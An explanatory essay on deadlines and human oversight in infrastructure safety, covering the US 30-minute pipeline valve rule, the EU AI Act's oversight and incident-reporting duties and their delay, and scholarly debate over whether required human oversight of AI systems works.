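A 2022 American rule requires pipeline companies to close the valves around a break within 30 minutes. It covers most new or largely replaced oil and gas transmission lines at least six inches across, so most of the existing network is exempt. Companies can use valves that close remotely or automatically. If they get permission to rely on valves that someone has to close on site, they must show in a drill that they can close them within 30 minutes, and repeat the drill every year.

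The 30 minutes begin when the company identifies a rupture. Before that, "notification of potential rupture", as the rule calls it, begins with signs such as an unexplained pressure drop of more than 10 per cent within 15 minutes. The company then follows its own written procedure to decide whether the pipe has ruptured. It should decide promptly, but the 30-minute limit does not cover the time this takes.

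At Marshall, staff closed the valves more than 17 hours after the pipe ruptured, but only a minute after they accepted that it had broken. They would have met the 30-minute deadline, because it starts when staff identify a rupture. In San Pedro Bay, the operators spent the night deciding whether there was a leak, so a limit on the time taken to close valves would not have made them act sooner either.

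The rule also requires a company to contact the local emergency call centre and share information as soon as it is notified of a potential rupture, including on older pipelines. This requirement might have helped more at Marshall, where a call on the first evening could have linked the low pressure seen in the control room to the oil that residents smelled. But staff would have had to treat the pressure drop as unexplained, and they thought they knew the cause.

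The evidence for remote valves is observational. The incidents that the National Academies reviewed leave little doubt that remote valves close faster than manual ones, but one of the two remote closures took longer than the new 30-minute limit. That limit did not come from a trial.

After the San Pedro Bay leak, investigators mostly recommended earlier warnings. The NTSB (2024) asked the Coast Guard to give harbour traffic staff audible and visual alarms for when an anchored ship comes too close to a pipeline, and to write procedures for telling pipeline companies about possible damage. If these had existed in January 2021, the company would probably have learned of the anchor strike months before the leak. The NTSB's letters list the operators' incorrect response to leak alarms among the safety problems, but none of the six recommendations sets a deadline for that response. The only recommendation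 on company management was for PHMSA to issue a bulletin encouraging pipeline companies to adopt safety management systems.

### What the EU AI Act requires of overseers

The European Union's AI Act puts its strictest duties on "high-risk" systems. In infrastructure, these are AI systems used as safety components in running critical digital infrastructure, road traffic, or the supply of water, gas, heating or electricity. The list leaves out oil pipelines and also railways, which the EU regulates mainly through separate rail law.

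"Safety component" is harder to interpret. Sharma and Pursiainen describe it as a component whose failure could endanger health, safety or property and seriously disrupt operations. An introductory passage of the original Act describes safety components as protecting the infrastructure without being necessary for it to function, and gives as examples systems that monitor water pressure or control fire alarms in cloud computing centres. A program that monitors the pumping station's pressure is therefore clearly covered. A learned controller that runs the pump might not be, although its failure could do more damage.

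Article 14 requires the provider, the company that develops the system or sells it under its own name, to design the system so that people can oversee it effectively. As far as is appropriate, the overseers must be able to understand the system's abilities and limits, detect anomalies, interpret its output, and disregard or reverse it. They must also be able to stop the system in a safe state, and be aware of automation bias. The Act does not forbid fully automatic operation.

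Article 26 applies to the deployer, the organisation that uses the system, such as a water utility. The deployer must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support, and monitor the system according to the provider's instructions. If the system may present a serious risk, the deployer must suspend its use and inform the provider and the authorities. It must also keep the system's automatic logs for at least six months, but six months of logs is too short a record to reveal drift as slow as that of the worn pump or the fouled cooling valve.

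The evidence supports some of these duties better than others. The accidents show that operators need authority and training. Awareness of automation bias is a weaker protection, since pilots who knew the correct response still obeyed a false engine alert. Manheim and Homewood object that the Act's central premise, that human oversight makes it possible to regulate AI systems, is "asserted without evidence".

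Articles 14 and 26 were due to apply to infrastructure from 2 August 2026, but an amendment that entered into force six days earlier moved the date to 2 December 2027, the National Law Review reports. Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026) explains that the date moved because technical standards were late and member states had been slow to set up their authorities. Mondaq's *The AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026) notes that the amendment keeps the duty to ensure that overseers are competent but weakens the more general duty on AI literacy, so companies now have to support their staff's AI literacy rather than ensure that it is sufficient.

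The requirements apply to a system already on the market before the new date only if its design changes significantly afterwards, though systems meant for public authorities have a separate deadline in 2030. *EU's AI Act Delays Let High-Risk Systems Dodge Oversight* (Soares, 2026) quotes a member of the European Parliament who calls this a loophole and warns that it rewards companies for selling risky systems early. If retraining a learned controller does not count as a significant design change, a controller sold in 2027 could behave quite differently by 2035 and still be exempt.

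### Two days to report

Article 73 sets deadlines for reporting serious incidents to the authorities. The provider must report as soon as it has established a link between the AI system and the incident, or a reasonable likelihood of one, and no later than:

| Incident | Time after the provider or deployer becomes aware of it |
|---|---|
| Serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 days |
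| Death | 10 days |
| Other serious incidents | 15 days |

The first report may be incomplete if the remaining information follows. The two-day limit is strict, but the word "irreversible" considerably narrows the range of incidents it covers. A blackout that ends the same evening may be serious but not irreversible, in which case a longer limit or none would apply. Near misses such as the two lost trains at Rosslyn would not count as serious incidents even if an AI system had caused them, because a serious incident has to involve actual harm.

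As with the valve rule, the time before anyone recognises the problem does not count towards the deadline. If a learned controller starts to drift in March and permanently cuts off a town's water on 1 September, the report is due on 3 September. That is too late to help the town, but the report could warn other utilities that use the same system. This benefit seems likely, but no trial has measured it.

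The amendment's new date applies to the parts of the Act that define high-risk systems and contain Articles 14 and 26. Article 73 is in another chapter, but it covers only high-risk systems, so it will probably have little effect on infrastructure before December 2027.

### Does required oversight legitimise bad systems?

The legal scholar Ben Green argues that rules like Article 14 can do harm. In *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms* (2022), he examined 41 policies, most of which assumed that a person can catch an algorithm's mistakes. He argues from experimental evidence that people mostly can't do this reliably. He also argues that the policies let an agency defend a faulty algorithm by pointing to the person who oversees it. The algorithm then stays in use, and the overseer takes the blame when something goes wrong.

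Green wants to shift the burden of proof to agencies. Before adopting an algorithm, an agency would have to show that using one is appropriate and provide evidence that the proposed oversight works. The public could then review the agency's case and reject it.

He was writing about government decisions such as whom to detain before trial, where nobody can observe what would have happened otherwise. Infrastructure is easier to oversee in this respect because a technician can measure the actual pressure in a water main with a gauge. But the rest of his argument applies well to infrastructure. For example, Metrorail's completed test forms left out the middle of the track circuit, yet gave managers a reason for confidence that the tests did not justify.

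Gaube and colleagues, in a March 2026 paper that cites Green, share his concern that overseers can create an illusion of control. They reply, in effect, that an organisation can design oversight. For monitoring to succeed, the right information must be available, and the overseer must notice it and interpret it correctly. To intervene successfully, the overseer must be able to act and have a workable action to take.

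These conditions help locate a failure. At Fort Totten, the information about lost trains was available, but operators could hardly notice it among thousands of similar alarms. At Marshall, people noticed the alarms but misinterpreted them, and more training might have helped. In the last 90 seconds of the Iberian blackout, no person could have acted in time, so more training would have done little.

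The paper also divides oversight into layers. An operator corrects single outputs as they appear, a developer looks for drift across many outputs and retrains the system, and a compliance officer enforces the rules. This division suits slow drift, since an operator who suspects it can pass the problem to someone with months of data. The arrangement works only if that person has the time and authority to respond, and nobody responded to Metrorail's work order.

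Gaube and colleagues turned their framework into a template and applied it to hiring, air traffic control, insulin delivery and medical diagnosis. In the hiring case, this revealed that two people shared the oversight and each might leave it to the other. That finding is useful but fairly modest. The paper defines oversight as effective if it makes harm less likely or less severe, and the four exercises did not measure harm. Gaube and colleagues also concede that regulators will find it difficult to turn oversight requirements into testable criteria.

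Manheim and Homewood are closer to Green. They accept that including a person can be useless or even harmful, and want companies to give a substantive argument that their particular arrangement works. They also distinguish oversight from control, which adds a practical test of whether the company has documented the control that an overseer can trigger. Where the system is too fast or too poorly understood for anyone to intervene usefully, it has to rely on limits set in advance. According to control theory, such limits work only if engineers know the system well and get enough feedback from it. They argue that no existing method is sufficient for some uses.

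Sharma and Pursiainen propose moving some human judgment to an earlier stage, through what they call "human-in-command" operation. People set the goals, safety limits and thresholds for escalation, and the AI works within them. They recommend this for crises, where routine data and procedures are not enough. Operators then don't have to react faster than a machine, but people can't set limits for dangers they haven't thought of. Sharma and Pursiainen therefore also call for substantial investment in simulator training and exercises. They base their argument on earlier research and did not run a trial.

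Green and his critics both accept oversight that has evidence behind it. They differ mainly over what should happen until that evidence exists. The AI Act lets a company use a high-risk system once it has met the Act's requirements, which do not include an experiment showing that the company's own overseers catch the system's errors, whereas Green would make the company wait for such evidence.

A water utility could run such an experiment before it buys a learned controller. It could plant 20 slow deviations in recorded data and decide beforehand that its overseers must find at least 18 of them, each within a month of its start. Finding all 20 would still be consistent with a miss rate of up to 14 per cent, and recorded data cannot reproduce the conditions of a night shift. But the result could count against the purchase. If the overseers found only eight and the utility bought the system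 anyway, citing their presence as a safeguard, it would be doing what Green describes.
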